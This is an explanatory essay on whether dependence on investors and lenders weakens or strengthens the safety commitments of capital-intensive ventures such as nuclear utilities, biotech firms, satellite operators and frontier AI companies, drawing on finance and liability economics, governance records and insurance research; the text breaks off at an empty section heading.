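# How dependence on capital markets shaped the safety commitments of capital-intensive technology ventures

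## What dependence on capital markets means, and what counts as a safety commitment

A capital-intensive venture must spend very large sums before its product earns enough to cover its costs. Examples include builders of nuclear power stations, developers of new medicines, operators of satellite networks and makers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. These ventures depend on capital markets, the private or public investors and lenders from whom firms raise money by selling shares or borrowing. Many have to raise more money several times before they make a profit.

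Many of them also make safety commitments, which are stated promises to limit harm to others. Some add a mission commitment, a stated purpose other than profit that the company says it will put first. Some people expect the need for money to weaken these promises, because safety work takes time and a venture that waits may pay more interest, forgo revenue or give up more ownership (the cost of delay). Others expect investors and lenders to strengthen them, since an accident can wipe out their investment. Still others think the need for money matters less than law and control rights, including the trusts, share classes and bonds that determine who can overrule whom.

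### Why some technologies need years of outside money

*Financial Dependence and Growth* (Rajan and Zingales, 1996) measures a firm's dependence on outside money as its capital expenditure minus the cash its operations generate, divided by its capital expenditure. A firm that invests $100 million in a year when its operations generate $30 million scores 0.7, so outsiders must supply 70 cents of every dollar invested. A score above 1 means that the firm's operations lose cash, and outsiders then pay for running costs as well as the investment.

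Rajan and Zingales assumed that technology explains much of the difference between industries. Some projects only work at a large scale, take years to yield any cash, or need continued investment. Pharmaceuticals need more initial investment and a longer wait for cash than textiles, and that should hold in Korea as well as in the United States. Among listed US companies in the 1980s, the typical firm raised a lot of outside money in the year it first sold shares to the public, raised less each year until about the tenth year, and needed roughly none after that. Steel companies stopped raising outside money almost at once, while computer makers used it for most of those ten years. The sample leaves out firms that had not yet listed, so it misses the early years when cash is usually shortest.

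*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Rented computing counts as a running cost, not capital expenditure, so a company can be extremely capital-intensive in the ordinary sense while owning few machines.

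A venture in this position watches its runway, the number of months it can operate before its cash is gone. If it has $30 billion and spends $1.5 billion a month more than it takes in, its runway is 20 months. In practice it has less time, because it must raise more money before its cash runs out. A firm faces a financing constraint when it cannot raise money, or cannot raise it cheaply, for worthwhile spending.

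### Private funding rounds

Young ventures mostly sell shares privately, in a series of funding rounds. The buyers in the early rounds are often venture capital firms, which invest on behalf of pension funds, endowments and similar institutions. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) uses a worked example to explain why these firms pay in instalments. A project costs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. It returns $10 million on average, so investing the full amount at once loses $1 million on average. Suppose an experiment can be run first, with a 10% chance of a good result that raises the chance of success to 10%. After a bad result, the project has no chance of success and the investor abandons it. After a good result, the project is worth $100 million on average, less the $11 million still to spend, or $89 million. A 10% chance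 of $89 million is worth $8.9 million, so an investor should pay up to that much for the experiment.

Raising money in rounds exposes a healthy venture to the risk that it will need its next round when funding is scarce across its whole sector, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. Investors can remove this risk by providing more money at the start, but then they give up part of their option to quit. The trade-off is most severe for the most novel technologies. Expensive experiments make it worse, and a test reactor alone can cost up to $4 billion.

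Investors also bargain for control. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 US companies, nearly all in the 1990s. The investors typically held a claim to about half of the company's value. They had a majority of board seats in 25% of cases, and founders had a majority in 14%. In the rest, neither side had a majority, and outsiders chosen by mutual agreement held the deciding seats. Investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of the financings even if management met every target, and in 69% if it missed them all.

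In all but one of the 213 financings, investors had a claim on the company's assets ahead of the founders if it failed. In 79%, investors could demand their money back after a set period, typically five years. In nearly 15%, they paid part of the promised sum at signing and the rest only after the company had reached agreed milestones or taken agreed actions. Control therefore tends to pass to investors when a company does badly and to return to founders when it does well. These rights over money and decisions affect a safety promise only when someone on the board chooses to use them for or against it.

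How investors monitor a venture also varies with its technology. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors monitored firms more often in industries with heavy research spending and few tangible assets.

Kaplan and Stromberg's median round was $4.5 million, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised $65 billion in a single private round in May 2026. The old contracts are a good guide to the kinds of rights that exist, but not to how the largest AI companies allocate them.

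### Loans and bonds

Repeatedly selling shares shrinks the portion that founders and earlier investors own, which is called dilution. The World Economic Forum (2026) argues that once a hardware company is installing repeatable equipment that earns revenue, selling more shares is an inefficient way to pay for it and debt is better suited.

A company can borrow from a bank or sell bonds, which are tradable IOUs. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, written by staff at the US regulator of share and bond markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains the terms. The company must pay interest and return the principal on time even if it is doing badly, and the lender gets no more than that if the company does well. If the company goes bankrupt, bondholders' claims come before shareholders'. Holders of secured bonds can seize the property the company pledged to them, such as a building or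 equipment.

Bondholders do not ordinarily vote for directors, so they influence a company mainly through covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet to avoid default or lender intervention. A covenant may cap further borrowing or require the company to maintain certain financial ratios, and a trustee checks compliance on the bondholders' behalf. Companies without a track record often have to pay higher interest and usually accept more covenants. When investors are eager for risky bonds, however, borrowers can issue them with fewer covenants, and the SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* warns readers about this "covenant-lite" debt.

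Debt also carries financing risk, because a company that plans to repay old bonds by selling new ones may find no buyers when the old bonds come due.

### Selling shares to the public

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States the company first files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which must describe the business, its finances and the risks that management thinks could seriously damage it. SEC staff review the disclosure and often ask for changes, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on IPOs. After the IPO, the company must publish quarterly and annual accounts.

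Public shareholders normally elect directors, and they have the last claim on the company's assets. Some companies sell the public a class of shares with fewer votes than the founders' class, which can leave outside shareholders with almost no say. An IPO tends to end venture capitalists' privileges. In 95% of the financings that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, the investors' special shares would convert into ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid.

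Two capital-intensive ventures made two of the largest share offerings on record in 2026. SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the total reached about $93.5 billion after the banks managing the sale bought extra shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. When suppliers buy shares, a venture may depend on one firm for both its equipment and its money.

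### Four kinds of commitment

Companies make safety promises in different places, from press releases to reactor licences. The useful way to sort these promises is by who can enforce them.

Courts usually cannot enforce a public pledge unless it illegally deceived customers or investors, so its force comes from reputation. In one such pledge, made at the White House in July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release.

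An internal policy binds staff for as long as management or the board wants it to. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Publishing such a policy makes breaking it somewhat more damaging to the company's reputation, but the company can still rewrite it.

A contract or charter term gives someone outside management a legal right. The other party to a contract can sue over a breach, and shareholders can sue over a breach of the charter, the company's founding document. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors are legally required to weigh that purpose but have wide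 discretion over the result, and members of the public who suffer harm generally cannot sue to enforce the duty.

A public authority enforces licence conditions and laws. The operating licence of a US nuclear plant includes technical specifications that state, among other things, when the operator must shut down the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine an operator that violates them, or order the plant to close.

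The less discretion management has over a promise, the better it works as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise hard or impossible to drop later. Some promises are hard to classify. A company that describes its safety policy in a prospectus becomes answerable for the accuracy of the description, but it does not promise investors that it will keep the policy.

### How a commitment can change

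Commitments seldom just survive or vanish. The table lists the changes worth telling apart and the evidence that would reveal each of them.

| Change | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | The promise disappears from the current text | Dated copies of the old and new versions |
| Weakened | The promise stays but asks for less, as when "will" becomes "aims to" | A line-by-line comparison of versions |
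| Reinterpreted | The words stay, and the company applies them to fewer cases | Records of particular decisions, or testimony from those who made them |
| Kept on paper but not met | The words stay, and the company does not do what they require | Inspection reports, test logs, incident records |
| Strengthened | The promise asks for more, or someone new gains the power to enforce it | A comparison of versions, plus signs that practice followed |

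A company's published commitments and its conduct can change independently, so they need different evidence. A company might promise outside testers four weeks with each new product but give them five days, and comparing published policies would not reveal this. Another might delete the four-week promise as redundant and still give testers a month. Archived web pages show changes in the text, but evidence of conduct has to come from records made by someone other than the company's publicity department. Such records are common in industries that are inspected and scarce elsewhere. A study that relies on published text will therefore find many changes in industries that post their promises online, and may miss unannounced failures to keep promises in any industry.

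### Cause and coincidence

Suppose a company closes a funding round in March and softens its testing policy in June. The new investors may have pressed for the change. But a rival may also have released a better product in April, or a regulator may have issued a rule in May that made the policy redundant. Engineers may have found that the old test measured nothing useful. Or the directors may have been planning the change for a year, and the investors may have bought in because they expected it, in which case the planned change helped bring in the funding.

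Economists studying finance and growth have faced the same difficulty. Countries with larger financial sectors tend to grow faster, but Rajan and Zingales stressed that this correlation does not show that finance causes growth. A third factor, such as a national habit of saving, could drive both, and lenders may lend more where they expect growth. Rajan and Zingales therefore looked for a pattern that these explanations would not easily produce. If finance promotes growth, industries that rely heavily on outside money should benefit more from well-developed financial markets than other industries in the same country. They found this pattern across a large sample of countries in the 1980s.

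Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied ventures that first received venture capital between 1984 and 2004. Those that started in boom years failed more often, but the ones that reached an IPO were worth more and held more frequently cited patents. Money and new technology tend to surge together, so the booms may simply have coincided with good inventions. To test this, they isolated the part of each boom that was unrelated to the arrival of new technology, and found that more capital did lead investors to back more novel ventures.

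By the same logic, a change in a safety promise is stronger evidence that investors influenced it if the change appears in ventures that were short of cash but not in richer rivals facing the same rules and competition. The evidence is stronger still if the shortage came from an outside shock, such as a general rise in interest rates, rather than from trouble with the product, because a faulty product can drain a company's cash and expose its safety lapses at the same time.

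### The industries compared

The question is worth asking of nuclear utilities, biotechnology firms, satellite constellations and frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models) because they all spend heavily before they earn revenue, their failures can hurt people who never bought the product, and they have made commitments specific enough to check. A utility may borrow for a decade before a reactor sells any electricity, and an accident can contaminate land well beyond the plant. Biotechnology firms often fund themselves by selling shares until a drug wins approval, while trial volunteers and patients bear the physical risk. Dead satellites can strike other operators' spacecraft, so operators commit to removing them from orbit. AI models can harm people who have never used them, through misuse or malfunction.

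The industries differ in who enforces a company's safety commitments. Reactor operators and drug developers work under detailed licensing law, whereas AI companies wrote most of their own early commitments. Comparing the industries helps in judging how much the law matters, but it is less useful for judging the effect of money, because all four need a great deal of it. That effect is easier to see by comparing well-funded and hard-pressed firms within each industry.

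## The case that reliance on investors weakens safety commitments

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. They wanted to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and thought this freedom would help them concentrate on doing good. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) cited those words in opposing OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Its signatories include several former OpenAI employees and the economists Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Luigi Zingales.

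Most of the theory behind this view comes from economists studying subjects other than safety, such as share prices, pay and product quality. Their combined work suggests that managers who care about safety may still cut it when they depend on outside money.

### What a delay costs a venture that is short of cash

Suppose a company has $300 million in cash and spends $25 million a month, so its money will last 12 months. It expects to finish a working prototype in month 10. It will then raise $600 million from investors who value it at $2.4 billion before their investment. The company will then be worth $3 billion, and the new investors will own 20% of it.

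Now suppose the engineers want six more months of safety tests before they declare the prototype finished. That moves the milestone to month 16, but the cash runs out in month 12, so the company has to raise money first. Investors who have not seen a working prototype value the company at, say, $1.4 billion. The company asks them for $700 million, because the extra $100 million pays for four of the six additional months. The new investors then own a third of the company.

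An otherwise identical rival with another $150 million in the bank can run the same tests and still raise money on the original terms.

| | No extra tests, $300m in cash | Six months of tests, $300m in cash | Six months of tests, $450m in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 12 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Milestone | Month 10 | Month 16 | Month 16 |
| Money raised | $600m, after the milestone | $700m, before the milestone | $600m, after the milestone |
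| Value before investment | $2.4bn | $1.4bn | $2.4bn |
| Share sold | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |

The tests cost the richer company $150 million, or six months of its spending, but they cost the owners of the poorer company more. If the prototype works, and the business is worth as much in month 16 as it would have been in month 10, the original owners' two-thirds stake is worth about $1.97 billion. Without the tests, they would have held 80%, worth $2.4 billion. Of the difference of about $430 million, $150 million is running costs and the rest goes to the new investors, who bought their shares cheaply.

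A one-month delay would have cost either company only $25 million. But the poorer company's costs jump when the promised tests outlast its spare cash, so that is when a company should be most likely to break a safety promise.

The lower price in this example partly reflects the chance that the prototype will fail, a risk the owners partly pass to the new investors by selling early. If $1.4 billion is a fair price, the early sale costs the owners nothing on average beyond the running costs. The argument therefore holds only if early investors pay less than their shares are worth. This can happen because managers know more about their product than investors do, so investors who fear buying into a bad company offer less than a good one is worth. Another possible cause is the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe. A founder who is more confident than the investors will also think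 the early price is too low, and will act on that belief whether or not it is correct.

Debt makes the cost of delay easier to see. A company that has borrowed $4 billion at 10% to build a plant owes $400 million a year in interest, or about $1.1 million a day. A month of extra tests costs about $33 million in interest, plus the revenue the plant would have earned. The daily cost is highest near the end of construction, when the company has borrowed nearly all the money and is carrying out its final safety checks.

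### Savings that shareholders cannot see

Companies can save money on safety in ways that outsiders do not notice. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, modelled managers who care about today's share price as well as long-run profit. They can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that would have paid off later. If that spending is recorded among ordinary operating costs, outsiders cannot tell the cut from a real improvement. Stein's examples are customer service and low prices that build market share. Staff training and repeat inspections are similar, since they cost money now to prevent accidents later.

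Shareholders in the model know that managers do this, so they discount reported earnings. The managers still make the cuts because, if they stopped, shareholders would go on assuming that earnings were inflated, and the share price would fall. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

Managers in the model keep cutting until one more dollar of earnings this year costs the company *c* dollars next year, where

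*c* = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα* / *r*)

Here *r* is the annual return shareholders require, *π* is the weight managers put on the current share price, and *α* is how strongly investors' forecasts respond to this year's earnings. If *π* is zero and *r* is 10%, *c* is 1.10, which is what shareholders would want. If *π* is 5% and *α* is 0.2, *c* rises to about 1.27. Managers will then cut hidden spending that would have returned 20%, even though shareholders would want any spending that returns more than 10%.

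Stein argues that a company with little spare cash puts more weight on its current share price (a higher *π*), because it will have to sell new shares and needs a good price for them. Knowing that the company must raise money later is enough to distort how managers run it now.

The economist Michael Jensen, by contrast, thought that market pressure disciplined managers who would otherwise waste money. He pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which suggests that managers have little reason to cut investment to please shareholders. Stein replied that prices would rise even if market pressure made managers short-sighted, because they would then approve only unusually profitable projects, and investors would especially welcome news of one. Jensen's evidence therefore fits both views, and Stein concedes that hidden cuts are hard to detect in company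 accounts.

Stein also thought the pressure was weaker for start-ups such as the biotechnology company Genentech. Investors learn little about an undeveloped drug from this year's earnings, so *α* is close to zero, and in the example above *c* falls to about 1.16. Many capital-intensive ventures are also years from a profit, but their investors watch other signals, such as trial results, launch dates and numbers of users. The same reasoning applies if managers can improve those signals by skimping on safety work that investors cannot see, though Stein did not model that case.

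### Effort goes to what investors measure

Even an honest manager has limited time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) models jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend more effort drilling basic skills and less encouraging curiosity. Factory workers paid for each item they produce may neglect the machines. In the model, the worker's burden depends on the total attention the job takes, so a bigger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be, and in some cases the best contract is a flat wage.

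Venture investors often weaken safety commitments by tying funding to progress. Some of the contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg read released part of the money only at agreed milestones. Even without such a clause, the price of the next round depends on progress. An investor can check whether a prototype runs or a drug trial has enrolled its patients. Safety is harder to check, because a careless company can go years without an accident. A founder with eight months to reach a milestone will tend to give safety whatever time is left.

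Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, weaker rewards, fits badly with the way investors fund risky projects. Investors who paid everything up front to protect safety work would lose the option to stop funding the project after a bad result.

A company can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A company follows this advice if it pays its safety team fixed salaries and keeps it separate from the staff working toward the milestone. This protects safety work only partly, because the managers who set the team's budget and decide whether to act on its findings still need the next funding round.

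Investors can also change what they reward. Aghion and Stein (2008) study a firm's choice between pursuing growth and pursuing profit margins, and note that the stock market's emphasis can shift from one to the other. If investors came to prize safety records, firms might put more effort into safety, but only into the parts that those records cover.

### Debt and quality that buyers cannot check

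Customers often learn how good a product is only after they have bought it. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make it harder for a company to convince buyers that it will keep quality high. Phillips and Sertsios (2011) explain in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* that a company that quietly lowers quality saves money at once but loses customers only when they notice. If it defaults in the meantime, its lenders bear the loss of those customers. Phillips and Sertsios describe such a cut as an involuntary loan from consumers that may help the company survive until business improves.

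Suppose a cut in safety spending saves $20 million this year and will lose $50 million of profit three years from now. Ignoring interest, the cut would lose the owners of a debt-free company $30 million. If the company is heavily indebted and has a 70% chance of defaulting within three years, its shareholders expect to bear only 30% of the later loss, or $15 million. The cut is then profitable for them, provided that they benefit from the $20 million first, either as a dividend or because it helps the company survive.

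The mechanism applies to safety when buyers cannot inspect it, as with aircraft maintenance. Airline data offer some support. Rose (1990) found in *Profitability and Product Quality* that less profitable US airlines tended to have more accidents between 1957 and 1986.

Maksimovic and Titman found that debt can instead strengthen a company's credibility if its assets would sell for a lot in liquidation. One explanation is that the owners of a debt-free company could cheat their customers, close the business and keep the money from selling its property. If lenders have the first claim on that property, the owners gain less by closing. The argument that debt weakens safety commitments is therefore weaker for a company with aircraft or data centres that others would buy than for one with a half-built reactor.

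### Firms that could not pay for the harm they cause

People who live near a plant may never buy anything from it, so it does not lose their business by harming them. They can sue, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this limit affects the precautions taken by judgment-proof firms, whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause.

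Let *x* be the cost of the care that a firm takes, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that care, and *H* the harm if an accident happens. The best *x* for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. If the firm is liable for any accident it causes but its assets *A* are less than *H*, the most it can lose is *A*. A firm that considers only its expected cost therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. Because *A* is smaller than *H*, it takes too little care, and a firm with very few assets takes none.

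Suppose a $30 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $50 million in harm, so it is worth buying. A firm with $1 billion in assets would lose at most $1 billion in the disaster, so the precaution saves the firm only $5 million on average, and the firm doesn't buy it. A firm with $10 billion in assets saves the full $50 million and buys it. A firm needs at least $6 billion in assets for the average saving to cover the $30 million price.

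Outside money can therefore help if it comes as equity. If the $1 billion firm sold more than $5 billion of new shares and kept the proceeds in the business, it would have enough at stake to buy the precaution. If it borrowed the money instead, its shareholders would still have only $1 billion of their own to lose. In the model, the weak incentive comes from having too little equity, whoever supplies it, so a founder who puts $1 billion into a company and never raises outside money has the same weak incentive.

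The firm's choice also depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would treat the $30 million precaution as proper care, buying it removes all of the firm's liability, even for the 0.5% chance of disaster that remains. The firm would then buy the precaution if its assets exceed $3 billion, instead of $6 billion, although this depends on courts being able to tell afterwards whether the firm took care.

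Shavell notes that the firm may also start a dangerous business that it should have left alone. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it would never have to pay most of them. Shavell's possible remedies include safety regulation, compulsory insurance and a minimum level of assets. A company could meet a minimum-asset rule by selling shares, in which case outside investors would help solve the problem.

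However, when a precaution costs money, the firm pays for it partly with money that accident victims could otherwise have collected, which can push poor firms towards more care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses this effect, which the economist Randolph Beard identified. The effect is tiny for rare disasters. In the example above, the firm had a 0.5% chance of losing the $30 million anyway, so the effective discount is only $150,000.

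Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, argues that for large firms the problem matters mainly in catastrophes, since they can pay for ordinary accidents. Customers also put some pressure on companies whose products hurt them, which bystanders cannot do. Together with Shavell's model, this suggests that the danger is greatest when a company with modest assets could cause a rare disaster that harms people who do not use its product.

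### Investors gain control as ventures raise more money

A founder who resists all these pressures may not remain in charge. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, tracked the boards of 7,780 US start-ups from 2002 to 2017. At the first financing, founders and other executives controlled the board in 47% of firms, the most common arrangement. By the fourth, investors controlled it in 62%. A board can dismiss the chief executive, approve large budgets and start the sale of the company, so whoever controls it controls most decisions that could alter a safety promise.

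Ewens and Malenko also found evidence that the need for money drives this shift. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, so many young companies no longer had to buy their own servers. In the industries that benefited most, investors became less likely to control the board, relative to other industries. Investor control also became less common as the supply of private capital grew. Investors controlled the board after the second round in 60% of companies first funded in 2003 but only about 25% of those first funded in 2013. A venture that many investors want to back can keep more control, even if it needs a lot of money.

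Founders may also lose their jobs. A speaker in a Stanford talk published by STVP (2024) reported that 52% of founders had been replaced by the third round of financing, and that each round raised the chance of replacement. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) found that only 15% of 11,929 venture-backed firms founded between 1995 and 2008 had replaced a founder. The sample included firms that never reached a third round, which may explain part of the gap.

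A new chief executive did not make the founder's promises and may feel less bound by them, especially if the board hired them to speed up growth. This step in the argument is plausible but indirect, because none of these studies measured safety. Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder made a successful sale or IPO more likely. A more experienced manager might also run a safer company.

OpenAI's history connects investors to a mission commitment more directly. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a business that could take investment, capped the investors' profits and left the nonprofit in control. OpenAI later reported that investors in its most recent rounds had insisted on special conditions. Some could withhold promised money, or reclaim their investment with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. The letter *Not for Private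 Gain*, which predates the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, quotes this account and objects that OpenAI never explained why a simpler structure required an end to nonprofit control. The investors were bargaining over part of the arrangement meant to protect the mission, though their stated concern was the unfamiliar profit cap.

### Founders who need no investors

The strongest objection is that people neglect safety even without pressure from investors. The Soviet state had no shareholders when it built the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where a reactor exploded in 1986 during a badly run safety test. A founder who funds a whole venture may be just as careless. Trout lists overconfidence, a lack of assets and competition as separate causes of too little care, and considers overconfidence common in young industries. A founder who is sure the product is safe will see no point in six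 months of tests, whoever pays for them. Racing to launch before a rival can also lead a company with plenty of cash to test too little.

Defenders of the view can accept all of this, because they claim that dependence on investors makes matters worse, even if other causes also contribute. In the first example above, six months of tests cost the richer company $150 million and the poorer one about $430 million if the prototype worked. If the same founder, with the same confidence and the same rivals, led either company and valued the tests at $300 million, the richer company would run them and the poorer one would not. A self-funded founder who becomes worried about safety can also order the tests that day, whereas one with two months of cash left must first persuade investors to pay for them.

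This reply narrows the claim to the problems that depend on outside money, which are the cost of waiting when cash is short, the pull of the next share price, the temptations of heavy debt and the loss of control. Examples of billionaires who neglect safety in companies they fund themselves do not refute this narrower claim. Having few assets and neglecting unmeasured work can weaken safety even in a company that has never had an outside investor, so these problems do not by themselves count against investors.

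## The case that investors and lenders strengthen safety commitments

In Shavell's model, a firm with $1 billion in assets skips a $30 million precaution that it would buy if it had sold enough new shares. People who see outside money as a safeguard build on this point. Outside money pays for tests, spare equipment and experienced staff, and the investors and lenders who supply it have a lot to lose in an accident. *Shareholders and the environment* (Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens, 2021) recounts how environmental economists came to a similar view around 1990, when Thomas Tietenberg wrote that the market, a former adversary, could become "a powerful ally".

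### Money for safety and for influence

A company with spare cash can cover the cost of the delays that safety work causes. Trout cites studies that link thin profit margins to unsafe products and workplace injuries, which fits Rose's findings on airlines.

The argument assumes that managers spend spare money on safety, but they may prefer to spend it on growth. Trout thinks frontier AI companies prefer growth. Their research budgets run to tens of billions of dollars a year, and they work hard to fix everyday errors because doing so wins customers. Research on rare catastrophes brings no quick advantage, and Trout argues that companies neglect it. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research deserved more priority.

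Capital also gives a company influence. A company that cannot afford to compete will struggle to show its rivals that a safer design works, or to get a hearing from lawmakers. Anthropic has justified building powerful AI by arguing that if others will build it anyway, some of the leading companies should be ones that care about safety. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released comparable policies within a year. But governments were asking for such policies at the time, so the rivals might have written them anyway. The argument fails if the company drops its safety commitments to raise money, or if its entry makes its rivals hurry.

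### Owners with everything in one plant

An accident that closes a company costs its owners its future profits as well as its present assets, a point Trout takes from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. Suppose the firm with $1 billion in assets also expects future profits worth $7 billion today. Its owners then have $8 billion at stake. The $30 million precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, which saves them $40 million on average. They buy it out of self-interest, even though they would never pay most of the $10 billion in harm to others.

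Lenders may have an even stronger interest in safety. If the company owes them $6.4 billion of the $8 billion, the shareholders have only $1.6 billion at stake. The precaution then saves the shareholders $8 million, so they would skip it, but it saves the lenders $32 million. Lenders also gain nothing extra when a gamble succeeds. They can write the precaution into the loan as a covenant, require the company to insure the plant and keep its licence, and send engineers to inspect.

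This reasoning works only if the accident that hurts outsiders also ruins the company. A reactor meltdown does both, and the US nuclear regulator has applied a version of the argument to reactor owners. A dead satellite that hits another operator's spacecraft costs its owner little, because the satellite had already stopped earning money. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the company's data centres are undamaged, and it loses only through lawsuits, regulatory action and departing customers.

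The wish to survive can also lead a company to take less care. Evans and Gilpatric found that a firm takes extra care when accident costs are the main threat to its survival. When poor profits are the main threat, each dollar spent on care brings bankruptcy closer, and the firm takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts. Trout thinks poor profits are the main threat for many AI start-ups, since they are more likely to fail by falling behind rivals than by causing a catastrophe. The invested-plant argument therefore applies better to an established operator with steady income than to a young company trying to reach its next funding round.

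### Disclosure and customers

Investors can insist on care only if they can tell careful companies from careless ones. Disclosure rules help them do this, and independent audits could help expose the hidden savings that Stein described. If an auditor reports that a company has cut its inspections, managers can no longer present the saving as better performance.

The best evidence that disclosure works comes from pollution reporting. In 1989 US authorities first published companies' own reports of the toxic chemicals they released. In a study described by Capelle-Blancard and colleagues, 436 companies lost an average of 0.28% of their share value, or $4.1 million each, on the first day. In a later study of 130 companies, those whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The falls may not have caused all of these cuts, since the worst polluters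 probably also faced pressure from regulators and neighbours.

Voluntary disclosure is harder to interpret. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people in 1984, shares in other chemical companies fell too. Companies that had already published more about their environmental record lost less. Investors may have trusted the more open companies, but companies can also publish good news and suppress bad news.

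Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that investors and insurers need a way to check that AI companies have the safeguards they promised, but many of the details are confidential and only experts can interpret them. Most outside assessments rely on public information. The researchers propose that independent auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the company.

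A prospectus has a different limitation, because its warnings are addressed to investors. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing covers harm to the public only where it might also harm Anthropic.

Customers can also reward care if they notice it and are the ones at risk. Chatbots that invent facts annoy the people who pay for them, so Trout expects competition to push companies to fix the problem. Reputation is a weaker incentive when customers judge an industry as a whole, because a careless company then benefits from its rivals' reputations. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, US operators concluded that one bad plant could ruin them all and set up an organization to inspect one another's plants.

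### When insurers act as regulators

An insured company has less reason to take care because its insurer pays for much of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's own efforts to prevent it outweigh the moral hazard, and Trout explains when that is likely.

Insurers can influence a company by making it pay part of each loss, charging it less if it is careful, inspecting it, or refusing to cover it until it improves. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

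Trout expects insurance to add the most against rare disasters that hurt bystanders. Research on pollution is broadly consistent with this. Insurance seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but cover for small, frequent pollution did little good and sometimes made it worse.

The type of insurer and the size of the policy matter too. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more of an insurer's attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses, and so do mutuals, which their policyholders own. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators founded a mutual that covers only members of their inspection body and uses that body's inspections to set premiums. The plant already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers when the accident happened, which counts against the idea that any insurer is enough,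 although nobody knows how many accidents that insurer's inspections prevented.

Clear and strict liability law also helps. If a company can escape liability by arguing that it was careful enough, its insurer may spend less by hiring good lawyers than by improving the company's safety. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about a breach hidden. Insurers also struggle with harm that appears decades later, such as disease from asbestos, because by then the company that caused it may no longer exist.

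Finally, the insurer must be able to price the risk. Insurers do this fairly well for dangers they have thought about, even with little data. A danger that surprises them can drive them out of the market, as terrorism did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Early nuclear power companies could not buy cover until the government stepped in. The amount of cover is also limited, and Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion.

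Frontier AI met few of these conditions when Trout wrote in late 2025. Insurers had begun to sell cover for smaller failures, such as chatbot errors. But ordinary policies almost always excluded failures of critical infrastructure, and their per-claim limits were far too low for a catastrophe. Insurers therefore had little money at stake in catastrophic accidents, where Trout thinks they could do the most good.

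### How far share prices fall after accidents

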